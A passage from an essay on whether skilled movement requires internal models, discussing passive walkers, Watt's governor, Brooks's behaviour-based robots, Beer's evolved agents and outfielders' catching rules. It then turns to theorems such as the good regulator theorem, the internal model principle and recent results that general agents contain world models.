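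The delay in sensory feedback makes an explicit estimate of the arm's position likely for fast movements of several joints, although a network could compensate for the delay without keeping the position in a separate state. A player who has such an estimate needn't be aware of it, and has hardly any time to be while serving.

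## Machines that act well without an internal model

Engineers have built machines that act well without an internal model of their bodies or surroundings, although a tennis player's brain probably needs one to predict where her arm is during a serve. Because engineers know what they put into these machines, the machines are easier to argue about than brains.

### Legs that walk by themselves

In *Passive Dynamic Walking* (1990), the engineer Tad McGeer described a machine that walks down a gentle slope with no motors to swing its legs and no computer to time its steps. The legs swing like pendulums, and gravity replaces the energy the machine loses whenever a foot hits the ground.

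McGeer used a simpler device, a wheel with spokes but no rim, to explain how such a movement can be steady. Suppose the wheel has eight spokes and all its mass at the hub, and it rolls down a slope from spoke to spoke. Each landing takes away half of its kinetic energy, and the drop between landings adds a fixed amount, *E*. If the wheel has energy *K* just after one landing, then just after the next it has

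*K*′ = ½(*K* + *E*)

A wheel that starts with 3*E* has 2*E* after the next landing, then 1.5*E*, then 1.25*E*. One that starts with 0.5*E* gains energy, reaching 0.75*E* and then 0.875*E*. The wheel's energy approaches *E* as long as the slope is steep enough to carry it over each spoke. It returns to the same speed after a push, although it can't detect the push and nothing in it specifies the speed.

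In *Efficient Bipedal Robots Based on Passive-Dynamic Walkers* (2005), Steve Collins, Andy Ruina, Russ Tedrake and Martijn Wisse applied this idea to walking on level ground, using small motors in place of gravity. Two of their three robots sensed only whether a foot was touching the ground, and their controllers only switched motors on or off once per step. To move each kilogram a given distance, one of these two used about as much energy as a person does, and about a sixteenth of the researchers' estimate for Honda's humanoid Asimo. The third robot learned to walk in less than 20 minutes of practice.

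In these robots, the body does much of what Asimo's controller does. But Asimo could stop, turn and climb stairs. Skilled control requires adjusting to changing circumstances, and McGeer's machine does very little of this because it recovers only from small disturbances.

### The Watt governor

A steam engine tends to speed up when its load gets lighter and slow down when its fire burns low. In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, Bechtel explains how James Watt kept the speed steady. The engine's flywheel turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at its end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise. A linkage then partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. If the engine runs too slowly, the arms fall and the valve opens.

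When the spindle turns steadily at Ω radians per second, an arm of length *l* hangs at an angle θ from the vertical, where

cos θ = *g* / (*l*Ω²)

and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. An arm half a metre long hangs at about 44 degrees when the spindle makes 50 turns a minute, and at about 60 degrees when it makes 60.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995) that minds might work more like this governor than like a computer. For contrast, he imagined a computerised governor that measures the flywheel's speed and compares it with the desired speed. If the two differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates how much the pressure should change, and works out how far to move the valve. Each step would depend on representations, but van Gelder thought that Watt's governor had none. He pointed out that standard explanations of Watt's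 governor never mention representations, and argued that the arms' angle doesn't even correlate properly with the engine's speed, because it lags behind whenever the speed is changing. His main reason was that the angle and the speed always determine each other, a relationship he thought too subtle for the concept of representation to capture.

Bechtel replies that the angle does stand for the speed. The flywheel's speed can't open or close a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to turn the speed into something the valve could use. Someone who didn't understand the governor would need to learn this. The lag means only that the angle is sometimes slightly out of date, and a state can stand for something it also helps to change.

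Bechtel has the better argument. The angle of the arms carries information about the engine's speed, the valve uses that information, and the angle can be wrong. If the belt that drives the spindle snaps, the arms drop as they would if the engine had stopped, so the valve opens wide and the engine races. We can explain the accident by saying that the arms misrepresented the speed. This is still a simple kind of representation, because the arms can't store a speed for later use.

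Van Gelder's imaginary governor needs a stored target speed to compare with the current speed, but neither he nor Bechtel finds a part of Watt's governor that stands for the target speed. The speed at which the engine settles depends on the length of the arms, the gearing, and how the linkage connects the arms to the valve. An engineer has to alter one of these to change it, as with the fixed thermostat. The engine also settles at slightly different speeds under different loads. A heavier load requires the valve to stay further open, which requires lower arms and therefore a slightly lower speed. Later engineers added adjustable springs to governors, which worked something like a dial. Watt's governor therefore represents the current speed, at least in a thin sense, but the target speed is only implicit in how he built it.

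### Using the world as its own model

The governor does only one thing, but Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, wanted machines that could do a series of things in a cluttered office. Most mobile robots at the time used their sensors to build a detailed description of their surroundings, planned a series of actions from it, and only then moved. If someone moved a chair in the meantime, the description was wrong.

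Brooks argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that for simple kinds of intelligence, explicit representations of the world only get in the way. He had already written in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) that "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot can look again instead of remembering, provided it senses the right things often enough. Jordanous (2020) emphasises that Brooks wanted to remove *explicit* representations. A robot without them could still have a great deal of information about the world built into it.

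Brooks also appealed to evolution. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and the first fish about 550 million years ago, but people have had writing for less than 5,000 years. He inferred that moving about and sensing a changing world must be the hard part of intelligence, and that reasoning is fairly simple once an animal can do both. He considered another explanation, that progress sped up because symbols were a powerful invention, but rejected it partly because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his. Under either explanation, the dates are weak evidence for his view of representation, because the animals that moved skilfully long before writing existed may still have had internal models.

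Brooks (1991) argued in *Intelligence Without Reason* that the way engineers happened to build computers had influenced how researchers thought about thinking, and that intelligence in living things is completely different.

His own design, the subsumption architecture, consists of layers, each of which connects sensors to motors and produces some behaviour by itself. An engineer builds and tests the simplest layer first, then adds others on top. His first robot, Allen, had a bottom layer that moved it away from obstacles. The second layer made it wander, picking a random direction about every ten seconds, and the third looked for distant places and steered it towards them. Layers can produce conflicting commands, so one layer can suppress another by replacing its signals. The suppressed layer takes over again as soon as the other stops sending.

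### How Herbert picked up a can

Herbert was a robot that wandered around offices at MIT and collected empty soda cans from desks. *A Behavior-Based Arm Controller* (Connell, 1988) describes the 15 behaviours that controlled its arm. They ran on eight small processors, and none of them contained a description of a can or a desk.

The robot used a laser scanner to look for shapes like soda cans. When it found one, it drove until its arm was in line with the can. The arm's own behaviours monitored the wheels and started when the wheels had stopped, without any signal from the scanner that there was a can to pick up.

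The hand rose from its travelling position to near the top of its reach and then moved straight down. When switches on its fingertips touched the desk, one behaviour made it bounce up and another moved it forwards and slightly down, so it hopped along the surface.

Two infrared beams crossed about two inches in front of the hand. If either beam detected something, the hand moved forwards. If there was something at the point where they crossed, the hand went straight up. Together these behaviours lifted the hand just above the top of a can and then moved it forwards, so that the can passed between the fingers. There the can interrupted another beam, which made the fingers close and the hand stop.

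Herbert then had to bring the can back. Connell had written a behaviour that retracted the arm whenever it stopped away from its parking position, in case it got stuck. The hand also stopped when it grasped a can, to give the fingers time to close, so the same behaviour brought the can in. He later added another that lifted the can before pulling it back, so that it wouldn't hit the desk. The wheels could not turn until the arm was parked.

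The robot's behaviours coordinated without sending each other messages about what they were doing. One behaviour changed the world, or the position of the arm, and another responded to the change. Brooks notes that this made the robot opportunistic. If someone put a can in its hand, the fingers closed and the arm retracted, although the robot hadn't looked for that can.

Herbert is a good example of a robot that reaches a goal without explicitly representing it. No part of the robot stood for "can in hand". To make it collect staplers instead, an engineer would have to replace the can finder and probably rework the hand's movements. But the robot still used plenty of information. An interrupted beam between its fingers showed that there was something to grasp, and timers kept the hand moving forwards for a moment after the infrared beams stopped detecting a can. Connell says that one group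 of behaviours contained "an operational representation" of the fact that objects often rest on surfaces. In Cummins's terms, this information was domain-implicit, since hopping along a surface finds cans only because people leave them there.

The arm also needed information about its own position, but surprisingly little. Connell counts seven yes-or-no facts, such as whether the hand had reached the top of its workspace, and eight possible directions of movement. The arm never calculated the hand's coordinates. He reports that the system worked but doesn't say how often it failed, so we can't tell how much reliability he gave up for this simplicity.

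Brooks's lab took a different approach with Toto, a robot meant to go to different places on request. Toto followed walls and corridors, assigned a separate behaviour to each landmark it found, and linked the behaviours for neighbouring landmarks. The behaviour for its current location became more active. When someone chose a destination by pressing buttons, activity spread from that landmark's behaviour through the links and directed the robot towards the destination. Toto therefore had a map and a state that varied with its goal and guided its movements. Brooks stresses that the map was spread across many small active parts, with no central store. This format is unusual, but people could redirect Toto without rebuilding it, which they could not do with Herbert.

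### Beer's evolved networks

Engineers designed all of these machines, so a sceptic could say that the models were in the engineers' heads. The cognitive scientist Randall Beer evolved his controllers instead. He started with simulated agents whose small neural networks had random settings, kept the ones that performed best, and made slightly altered copies of them. After many rounds, he studied how the best networks worked.

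In work published in 1992, Randall Beer and John Gallagher evolved networks that could make a simulated six-legged insect walk. Whether the networks needed sensors for the angles of the legs depended on the conditions in which they had evolved. Networks that always had the sensors came to rely on them, and the insect walked badly without them. Networks that evolved without the sensors generated a stepping rhythm by themselves. When the sensors were available only some of the time, evolution produced networks that used them when possible but could also work without them.

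*The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Beer, 2003) describes a later simulated agent that moved left and right to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. It had seven distance sensors, and five neurons connected these to the two neurons that controlled its movement. The agent first centred itself under the object, then moved back and forth to scan it, and finally either stayed or moved away.

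Beer sometimes swapped a circle for a diamond, or the reverse, while the object was falling. The agent responded to the new shape if he swapped them early and to the old one if he swapped them late. Its commitment to one response grew gradually between those times, so he couldn't identify a single moment when it decided.

This counts against the idea that part of the network switches on for "circle". But when the shapes were exchanged late, the agent still responded to the old shape while its sensors faced the new one, so its network, or the position it had moved to, must have carried information about what it had seen earlier. In such a small agent, we can look for that information without deciding whether the network or the agent's position is a "representation". Beer himself doubted that the term helps to explain how the agent works.

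### Catching a ball without predicting where it will land

People may also rely on observing the world instead of an internal model. The physicist Seville Chapman showed in 1968 that a baseball outfielder could reach a high ball's landing point by watching how the ball appears to rise, without first predicting where it will land.

Suppose the ball leaves the bat with horizontal speed *v* and vertical speed *w*. If we ignore air resistance and the height of the fielder's eyes, its height after *t* seconds is *wt* − ½*gt*². It lands at time *T* = 2*w*/*g*, so we can also write the height as ½*gt*(*T* − *t*). A fielder standing at the landing point is then a horizontal distance *v*(*T* − *t*) from the ball. If α is the angle at which she has to look up, then

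tan α = ½*gt*(*T* − *t*) / *v*(*T* − *t*) = *gt* / (2*v*)

For a fielder in the right place, tan α therefore rises at a steady rate. It doesn't if she is standing too far back or too far forward. With a horizontal speed of 15 metres per second and a vertical speed of 20, the ball lands after about 4.1 seconds, 61 metres away. The values of tan α are:

| Where the fielder stands | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds |
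|---|---|---|---|
| At the landing point | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| 10 metres too far back | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 10 metres too far forward | 0.42 | 0.96 | 2.57 |

If the rise in tan α slows down, the fielder should run forwards, and if it speeds up, she should run back. If the fielder who is 10 metres too far back runs forwards at about 2.5 metres per second, she reaches the landing point just as the ball arrives. Her distance from the ball is then (*v* + 2.5)(*T* − *t*), and tan α again rises steadily, by about 0.28 a second. So she can run at whatever speed keeps the rise steady, without calculating *v*, *w* or the landing point.

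The rule works even if air resistance changes the ball's path. When the ball comes down to eye level, its height above her eyes is zero, so tan α can still be large only if her distance from the ball is zero too. If she can run fast enough to keep tan α rising steadily to the end, she must meet the ball.

Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes filmed people catching balls and found that they ran in a way that kept the rise of tan α close to steady. They generally didn't run to the landing point and wait there, as we might expect if they knew where it was. (Catchers can also be wrong about what they are doing, so asking them doesn't settle it.)

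Boris Belousov, Gerhard Neumann and colleagues objected in *Catching Heuristics Are Optimal Control Policies* (2016) that a catcher with an internal model might behave the same way. They simulated a catcher that had a model of the ball's flight but only noisy and delayed sight of the ball, and calculated how it should run. When it had time to keep watching the ball, its best movements matched the four main rules researchers had proposed, including Chapman's. When watching would have slowed it too much, it turned away, ran to where it predicted the ball would be, and looked for the ball again.

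A model and a simple rule can produce the same path, so a fielder's path alone doesn't show which she is using. Nor does the match show that people who follow the rule have a model. A theorist can use a model to work out the best policy, and someone else can then follow that policy without the model, as with the chess endgame table. The catches a fielder makes after turning her back on the ball are better evidence of a model, because Chapman's rule can't guide her when she can't see the ball. She needs a prediction, or at least a memory of where the ball was going.

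Even when the rule is enough to explain how the fielder gets to the ball, it doesn't explain why she is trying to. Someone who wanted to avoid being hit could watch the same angle and run so that it didn't rise steadily. Whatever makes the fielder apply one rule rather than the other varies with her goal.

### Behaviour without a goal

Ralf Der and Georg Martius removed the goal from training too. In *Novel Plasticity Rule Can Explain the Development of Sensorimotor Intelligence* (2015), they gave simulated and real robots a simple neural controller and a rule for changing its connections while the robot moved. The rule contained no reward or task description and used correlations between changes in what the robot sensed at slightly different times.

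The robots nevertheless developed coordinated rhythms that suited their bodies. Simulated six-legged robots began moving their legs in gait-like patterns, and a humanoid with its hands on a wheel started turning it. In each case, a small chance movement changed what the robot sensed, and the rule strengthened connections that kept the movement going. These robots are a better example of acting without a goal than of acting without a model, because the rule uses a simple mapping from sensor changes back to the motors. Der and Martius's earlier controllers learned to predict their own sensor readings.

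The robots' behavior is hard to call skill, because nothing makes turning the wheel the outcome they are supposed to produce. If the humanoid stopped turning it and began to sway instead, it wouldn't have failed at anything. Observers pick out wheel-turning because it looks useful to them. The robots do maintain coordination by responding to their bodies and surroundings, and a later process could shape that coordination into a skill by rewarding some of the results. Training the humanoid to turn the wheel on request would require a measure of success and some way of communicating the request to the robot.

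### What the world can't supply

David Kirsh replied to Brooks in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991). He accepted that a surprising amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, as long as an animal's senses pick up the properties that matter for its task. But he thought that, without concepts, this approach would be hard to extend to predicting what someone else will do, taking precautions against a danger that hasn't appeared yet, or following a new recipe. One of his more ordinary examples was working out how much paper one needs to wrap a package, when one can't yet see the package wrapped.

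Brooks had already complained about objections of the form "But it can't do X". He argued that nobody complains that a medical program can't climb mountains, and that an elephant's intelligence is worth studying even though elephants don't play chess. This is a fair defence of the robots, but a weaker one of his claim that the approach will eventually explain all of intelligence. He admitted that both sides had only "vague hopes" about how far their methods would generalise.

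In *Doing without Representing?* (1994), Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio asked which problems require representations, and called them representation-hungry. In some, the agent has to respond to things that are absent, don't exist or are merely possible. Bechtel gives long-range planning as an example. In others, the relevant things are present but have nothing in common that a simple sensor could detect. Suppose Herbert, which could recognise the shape of a can, had been asked to collect only the cans whose owners had finished with them. A can might be empty, its drink might have gone flat, or its owner might have left for the day. To sort all these cans correctly, a robot would need some internal state that grouped them together.

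An unachieved goal is not always representation-hungry. Herbert's goal was absent until it had the can, but at every step something present could trigger the next one. The same is true of the fielder who can see the ball. An agent has a much stronger need for a representation when no such trigger is present, or when the same surroundings call for different actions depending on what it is trying to do. The second condition applies to a grandmaster who needs only a draw, and it applied to Toto.

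Clark and Toribio's argument explains why examples such as the governor can't show that agents never need representations, because the governor's engine is always there to drive its arms. The argument doesn't show that skilled movement is usually representation-hungry, or that the representation has to be explicit or resemble a sentence. A lasting change in how a network responds might be enough to keep track of something absent.

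In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007), Dreyfus praised Brooks for doing without internal models. But he thought Brooks's robots avoided the hardest problem, which was how an agent can tell what is relevant as its situation changes. Their designers had decided in advance which few features the robots would respond to. Herbert, for example, closed its hand whenever something broke the beam between its fingers, whatever else was going on. Dreyfus also objected that the robots didn't learn, so their past successes and failures couldn't change how a situation affected them. He thought Freeman's theory of the brain was a better guide.

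This criticism is right about Herbert, and proponents of representations could agree with it, but they would doubt the critic's remedy of learned responses without representations. Trained neural networks are the obvious way to test how far such responses can go.

### What today's trained policies kept

Brooks listed automating the construction of behaviours among the problems his approach still had to solve, and training does this. Model-free reinforcement learning uses reward to train a policy that has no built-in component for predicting the consequences of its actions. Such a policy often chooses a new movement many times a second, so it can respond to changes as Herbert did, by sensing its surroundings again. But it lacks Herbert's separate behaviours, which an engineer could list, so its designers can't rule out an internal model by pointing to the wiring.

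For *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), Joonho Lee, Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues trained a walking policy in simulation and then used it on a real four-legged robot. The robot crossed mud, snow and rubble without cameras to guide its steps, by responding to measurements from its joints and body. This is close to Rodney Brooks's idea that robots can act on what they sense without an internal model of the world. But the policy also used a record of recent measurements, because a single reading isn't enough to tell whether a leg has slipped or hit an obstacle. It also received a walking direction as an input, so an operator could redirect the robot without retraining the policy.

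Vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a verbal instruction and output movements, depart further from Brooks in this respect. Someone can ask the same robot, at the same table, for the cup or for the spoon. The objects on the table don't determine which one the robot should reach for, so the instruction has to affect its movements, even if it still relies on fresh images to guide its hand.

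Other researchers have reintroduced internal models. In *DayDreamer* (2022), Philipp Wu, Alejandro Escontrela and colleagues had a four-legged robot learn to predict the results of its actions and practise on those predictions. Starting on its back, it learned to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour, without a simulator. The model reduced the amount of real-world practice the robot needed, which is a good reason to build one. The 2005 robot that learned to walk in less than 20 minutes had much less need for a model because of its body. According to a recent theorem, sufficiently general agents must contain a world model, but neither robot had to do much more than walk, so the theorem may not apply to them.

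## What a successful controller must contain, according to the theorems

Lee's and Wu's four-legged robots both learned to walk, though only Wu's had a built-in model of its surroundings. Examples like these can't establish what every successful controller must contain, but a theorem might, because it can cover all controllers that succeed at some task, whatever engineers put into them. However, "model" means different things in different theorems, as it does in AI research generally. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that people use "world model" for video generators, learned simulators and much else, and that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a model of the world.

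### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They define a good regulator as one that makes the outcome as predictable as possible. For a heater that has to cope with the weather, the outcome is the indoor temperature. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) notes that Conant and Ashby also assume the regulator knows the state of the system perfectly.

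Suppose that in the same weather the heater sometimes runs high and sometimes low. If the two settings lead to different temperatures, the heater could make the temperature more predictable by always using the setting that produces the more common temperature. If they lead to the same temperature, switching between them adds complexity for no benefit. So the simplest of the best regulators has one fixed response to each kind of weather. Conant and Ashby count this matching of responses to weather as a model of the weather.

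This is a very weak sense of "model". The robot vacuum's list qualifies, since it pairs each tile with a direction. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) objects that the response could be the same in every state. If a house is so well insulated that the weather makes no difference, the heater can stay on one setting all year, and that setting still counts as a model of the weather. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) adds that the proof covers only regulators without unnecessary complexity, not every good regulator, as the theorem's original title claims. The theorem also has almost nothing to do with goals. A heater that kept the room at exactly 45 degrees in all weathers would be a perfect regulator by this measure, because the temperature would be perfectly predictable.

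John Wentworth, who had criticised the theorem along these lines, proposed a repair in 2021. His regulator observes something about the system and stores information about it. It is then given one of many possible tasks, and must act using only the task and what it stored. Imagine a gardener who looks at the evening sky and must decide the next morning, before she can see outside, whether to order new plants in case frost killed hers. If replacing them always costs the same, she only has to remember "replace" or "don't". If she finds out the cost in the morning, and it could be anything, she has to remember how likely frost was. Wentworth proved that when the possible tasks are varied enough, the stored information must include the whole probability distribution over the system's states, given what the regulator observed.

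That is a model in a much more ordinary sense, and the regulator needs it because the tasks vary and it has to remember information until the task arrives. A regulator that can look again at that point, as Brooks recommended, doesn't have to store anything. Wentworth's conclusion also concerns only the environment, since the regulator is given its goal later and doesn't have to store it in advance.

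### Why a heater needs an integrator

The internal model principle, a control engineering theorem by Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham (1976), has a firmer conclusion but a narrower scope. It applies to controllers that have to remove an error completely despite a disturbance they can't measure.

Let *x* be the number of degrees by which a room is above its target temperature, *u* the extra heat from a heater, and *d* the effect of a draught. In suitable units,

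d*x*/d*t* = −*x* + *u* + *d*

With a draught of *d* = −6 and no extra heat, the room settles six degrees too cold. The simplest remedy is to heat in proportion to the error *x*, so that *u* = −*kx*. The room then settles at *x* = *d*/(1 + *k*), which is two degrees too cold if *k* is 2 and one degree too cold if *k* is 5. A larger *k* shrinks the error but can't remove it, because this heater gives extra heat only while the room is too cold. Watt's governor has the same fault, which is why the engine runs slightly slower under a heavier load.

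The fault disappears if the controller also adds up the error over time and stores the total, *w*:

*u* = −*kx* + *w*,  d*w*/d*t* = −*mx*

*w* grows while the room is too cold and stops changing only when *x* is zero. By then *w* has reached 6, which exactly cancels the draught. Engineers call the part that keeps this running total an integrator.

A controller that removes the error for every constant draught must contain something that holds a steady value with no input, and that settles at a different value for each draught. This is because the controller's input is zero once the error has gone, whether the draught was strong or weak, but it has to go on supplying 6 units of heat against one draught and 3 against another. More generally, Francis and Wonham showed that the controller must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. For a constant disturbance, an integrator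 is such a copy, because its output stays constant when its input is zero. To cancel a disturbance that rises and falls at a fixed frequency, the controller needs an oscillator with that frequency.

The proof assumes that the system is linear, that the controller works from the error, and that control still succeeds after small changes in the equipment. Without such requirements, the conclusion need not hold. For example, a heater fixed at 6 units cancels one particular draught without an integrator, but it fails when the draught changes.

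The stored total, *w*, is a fairly good candidate for a representation of the draught, because it varies with the draught and the controller uses it to set the heat. It can also be wrong about the draught and persist after the draught has gone. If someone shuts the window, *w* stays near 6 for a while and the room overheats. It doesn't represent the target temperature, which has to come from something like a dial before the controller can calculate an error. The principle does apply to the target if the target moves. To follow a steadily rising target without falling behind, the controller must contain a model of how the target rises, though it can still get the starting value from outside.

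### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues asked what an agent must have learned if it can carry out many different instructions. They define a world model as a set of estimates of how the environment responds to actions. For every action *a* and every pair of states *s* and *s*′, the model estimates, to within a known error, the probability *P* that taking *a* in *s* leads to *s*′.

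They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that the probabilities of moving between states don't change, and that the agent sees the current state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, which takes a goal as an input. The simplest goals require something to be true now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine these in a fixed order, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, *n*. A goal can also offer alternatives, as in one of their examples, where a maintenance robot must either repair a machine by a series of actions or find an engineer and alert her.

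The agent can fall short of the best possible agent, and its failure rate, δ, measures by how much. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.04 must achieve it at least 76.8 per cent of the time. The theorem requires this for goals up to depth *n*.

The proof is a procedure for extracting the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose that the robot vacuum's wheels sometimes slip when it drives left from tile 37, and we want to know *P*, the chance that it reaches tile 36. We give it a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can start by driving left, and must then try the move from tile 37 ten times and reach tile 36 *at most k* times. Or it can start by driving right, and must then make the ten attempts and reach tile 36 *more than k* times. Since it can't influence how often its wheels slip, it can improve its chances only by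 choosing the likelier alternative, and its first move shows us which one it chose.

If *P* is 0.7, the chance of at most six successes in ten attempts is about 35 per cent, so with *k* = 6 the best choice is to drive right. The chance of at most seven is about 62 per cent, so with *k* = 7 it is to drive left. We raise *k* from zero, see the vacuum switch from right to left at 7, and estimate *P* as 7/10. A less reliable vacuum may pick the wrong alternative when their chances of success are close. With a failure rate of one half, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8. More attempts would give a better estimate but also make the goal deeper. Each attempt adds two sub-goals and the opening move adds one, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21.

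By applying this procedure to every combination of states and actions, we get estimates *P̂* of all the probabilities. Theorem 1 limits their error:

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a probability of one half, the largest possible errors are:

| Failure rate | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
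| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.07 |

An agent that often fails can therefore still reveal a lot about its environment if it performs reasonably well on very long goals. This is less true of rare events. For a transition that happens once in a hundred tries, a failure rate of 0.04 at depth 50 guarantees only that the estimated probability is within about 0.02 of the true one. That margin is twice the probability itself, so the agent might never have learned that the transition can happen.

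Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, and agents trained on longer records could handle deeper goals. Regardless of record length, the agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, so Theorem 1 gave no useful guarantee for them. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* was the greatest depth at which the agents' average failure rate was at most 0.04. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on the strict assumption that an agent does well at every goal. But the environment had only 100 combinations of state and action, far fewer than a robot would face in a real kitchen.

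### Containing a model without using it

Theorem 2 deals with agents that care only about the result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this sort reveals no useful limits on any of the probabilities. It needs to know which action is most likely to produce the result, but not how likely. Someone can know that a stuck door opens more often when she kicks it than when she pushes it, without knowing whether kicking works nine times in ten or one time in ten.

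Neither theorem settles whether most skilled control requires a world model. A walking robot has to act now to be upright several steps later, so Theorem 2 doesn't exempt it from needing one. But it has only one or a few tasks, so Theorem 1 doesn't require it to have one. The same is true of Herbert, which collects soda cans.

Where Theorem 1 does apply, Richens and colleagues caution that it proves a world model exists in the agent's policy, but not that the agent uses it to plan. A vacuum could, for example, contain a separate list of moves for each goal in the proof. The lists could differ only in their first entry, because after that the vacuum just has to keep returning to tile 37 and driving left. We could still work out *P* by checking where the first entries switch from "right" to "left", yet nothing in the vacuum would predict anything. The world model would be implicit in the lists,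 much as perfect play is implicit in the endgame table. An earlier conference version of the work was titled *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025). "Contain" is a better word than "need", since the agent needs only the right responses, and the world model is implicit in those.

Brooks could accept all of this, even though Richens and colleagues set out to challenge his view that the world is its own best model. He objected to explicit models, so a theorem about the information in a robot's responses doesn't contradict him. But it does mean that his approach can't avoid the effort of learning how the world works, and that effort was a large part of what made internal models unattractive.

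A sceptic might also object that the proof relies on goals hardly anyone would set, such as having a vacuum succeed at most seven times out of ten, and that an agent that does well at them has more or less been answering questions about probabilities. Richens and colleagues reply that the proof uses only a small set of goals and that many other sets would probably work. That is plausible, but until somebody proves the theorem for more ordinary goals, we can't say how general a household robot would have to be before the theorem applied to it.

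Researchers often use interventions to show that a network has a world model, but Richens and colleagues warn that this risks circular reasoning. An earlier result by Richens and Everitt implies that an agent that adapts well to enough interventions must have a causal model of its environment. Anyone who assumes that the agent will respond sensibly to interventions has therefore already assumed that it has a model. But an experimenter often doesn't need that assumption. If she alters the activity in a robot vacuum's network to shift its apparent position, and the vacuum then steers as though it were there, she has observed a sensible response. She risks circular reasoning only if she builds that response into her definition of a world model or assumes it in cases she hasn't tested.

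### Agents that can't see everything

Theorem 1 assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment and never acts at random. Neither is true of a tennis player. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

For agents that sometimes choose at random, the failure rate has to be below one half. This is because a vacuum that tosses a coin to decide whether to drive left or right still does at least half as well as the best agent, but we can't learn anything about *P* from its choices. Below one half, random choices make the estimates less accurate but still useful. For a probability of one half and a failure rate of 0.04, they raise the guaranteed error at a depth of about 50 from 0.10 to 0.19.

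Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't act at random. The agent can choose between succeeding several times in a row and failing several times in a row, instead of counting successes. These goals are a little less strange, and the error shrinks faster as they get deeper.

Cifuentes points out that, oddly, the proof for partial observation works even if every state looks the same to the agent. A blindfolded agent can move at random until it has made all its attempts, and only its first choice requires skill. It may then achieve its goal without ever finding out. It can do this reliably only because the goals refer to the real states of the environment, so choosing well requires knowing the real probabilities. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the result would no longer hold, and a blindfolded agent could be perfect while knowing nothing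 about its surroundings. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly, because moving at random would no longer be good enough.

In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (2026), Goyal and Yadav assume that one can question an agent repeatedly by resetting its episode and recreating the same history, at least approximately. They conclude that an agent that is optimal for enough goals must implicitly contain a model that predicts what it will observe. Such a model seems closer to what a skilled person might have, since a player can learn what she is likely to see next without learning the true state of everything behind it.

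### Two hundred bits about a floor

All these results require many goals, so they leave open what an agent with a single goal must contain. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, give an exact answer for one measure. They ask how much an observer who knows nothing about an environment would learn from being told which policy is best there. For an environment with *n* states (*n* now counts states, not depth) and *m* actions, the answer is

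*n* log₂ *m* bits

The vacuum's floor has 100 tiles and it can move in four directions, so its list carries 200 bits about the floor. The proof depends on a symmetry. If we swap the effects of two actions on some tile, the best list for the new floor is the old best list with those two actions exchanged on that tile. Each of the *m*ⁿ possible lists, for *m* actions and *n* tiles, is therefore best for an equal share of all possible floors. Learning which list is best narrows the possible floors to a fraction 1/4¹⁰⁰ of them, which is 200 bits of information. The figure is the same wherever the dock is, and for any other reward that isn't equal everywhere.

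Two hundred bits is very little compared with a complete description of how the floor responds, which would need 39,600 independent probabilities, each with unlimited decimal places. The calculation also assumes an observer who starts with no idea what any action does. Someone who already knew that "left" usually moves the vacuum left would learn less from the list. Still, the result explains how an agent without a world model can still have information about the world. Its actions have to fit its surroundings, and that fit is itself information. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form this information takes inside the agent.

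### What a doorstop believes

Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that covers far more controllers than any of the others but has a much weaker conclusion. They wanted to reconcile Conant and Ashby's claim with the many simple agents, including Beer's, that seem to manage without models.

One theorem about good regulators applies to an agent, an environment and a set of acceptable situations. The agent is a good regulator if the acceptable situations include a group that it never leaves once inside. An observer can always treat such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently when its sensor readings change.

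For example, suppose a thermostat reads a room's temperature once a minute and switches the heating on at 20 degrees and off at 24. The room starts at 20 degrees. Between readings, it warms by one degree if the heating is on and cools by one degree if it is off. Just after the thermostat responds to a reading, the room is therefore between 20 and 23 degrees if the heating is on, and between 21 and 24 if it is off. An observer can say that at those moments the thermostat "believes" the room is between 20 and 23 degrees whenever the heating is on. When the heating switches on or off, the belief changes to one that fits the new reading.

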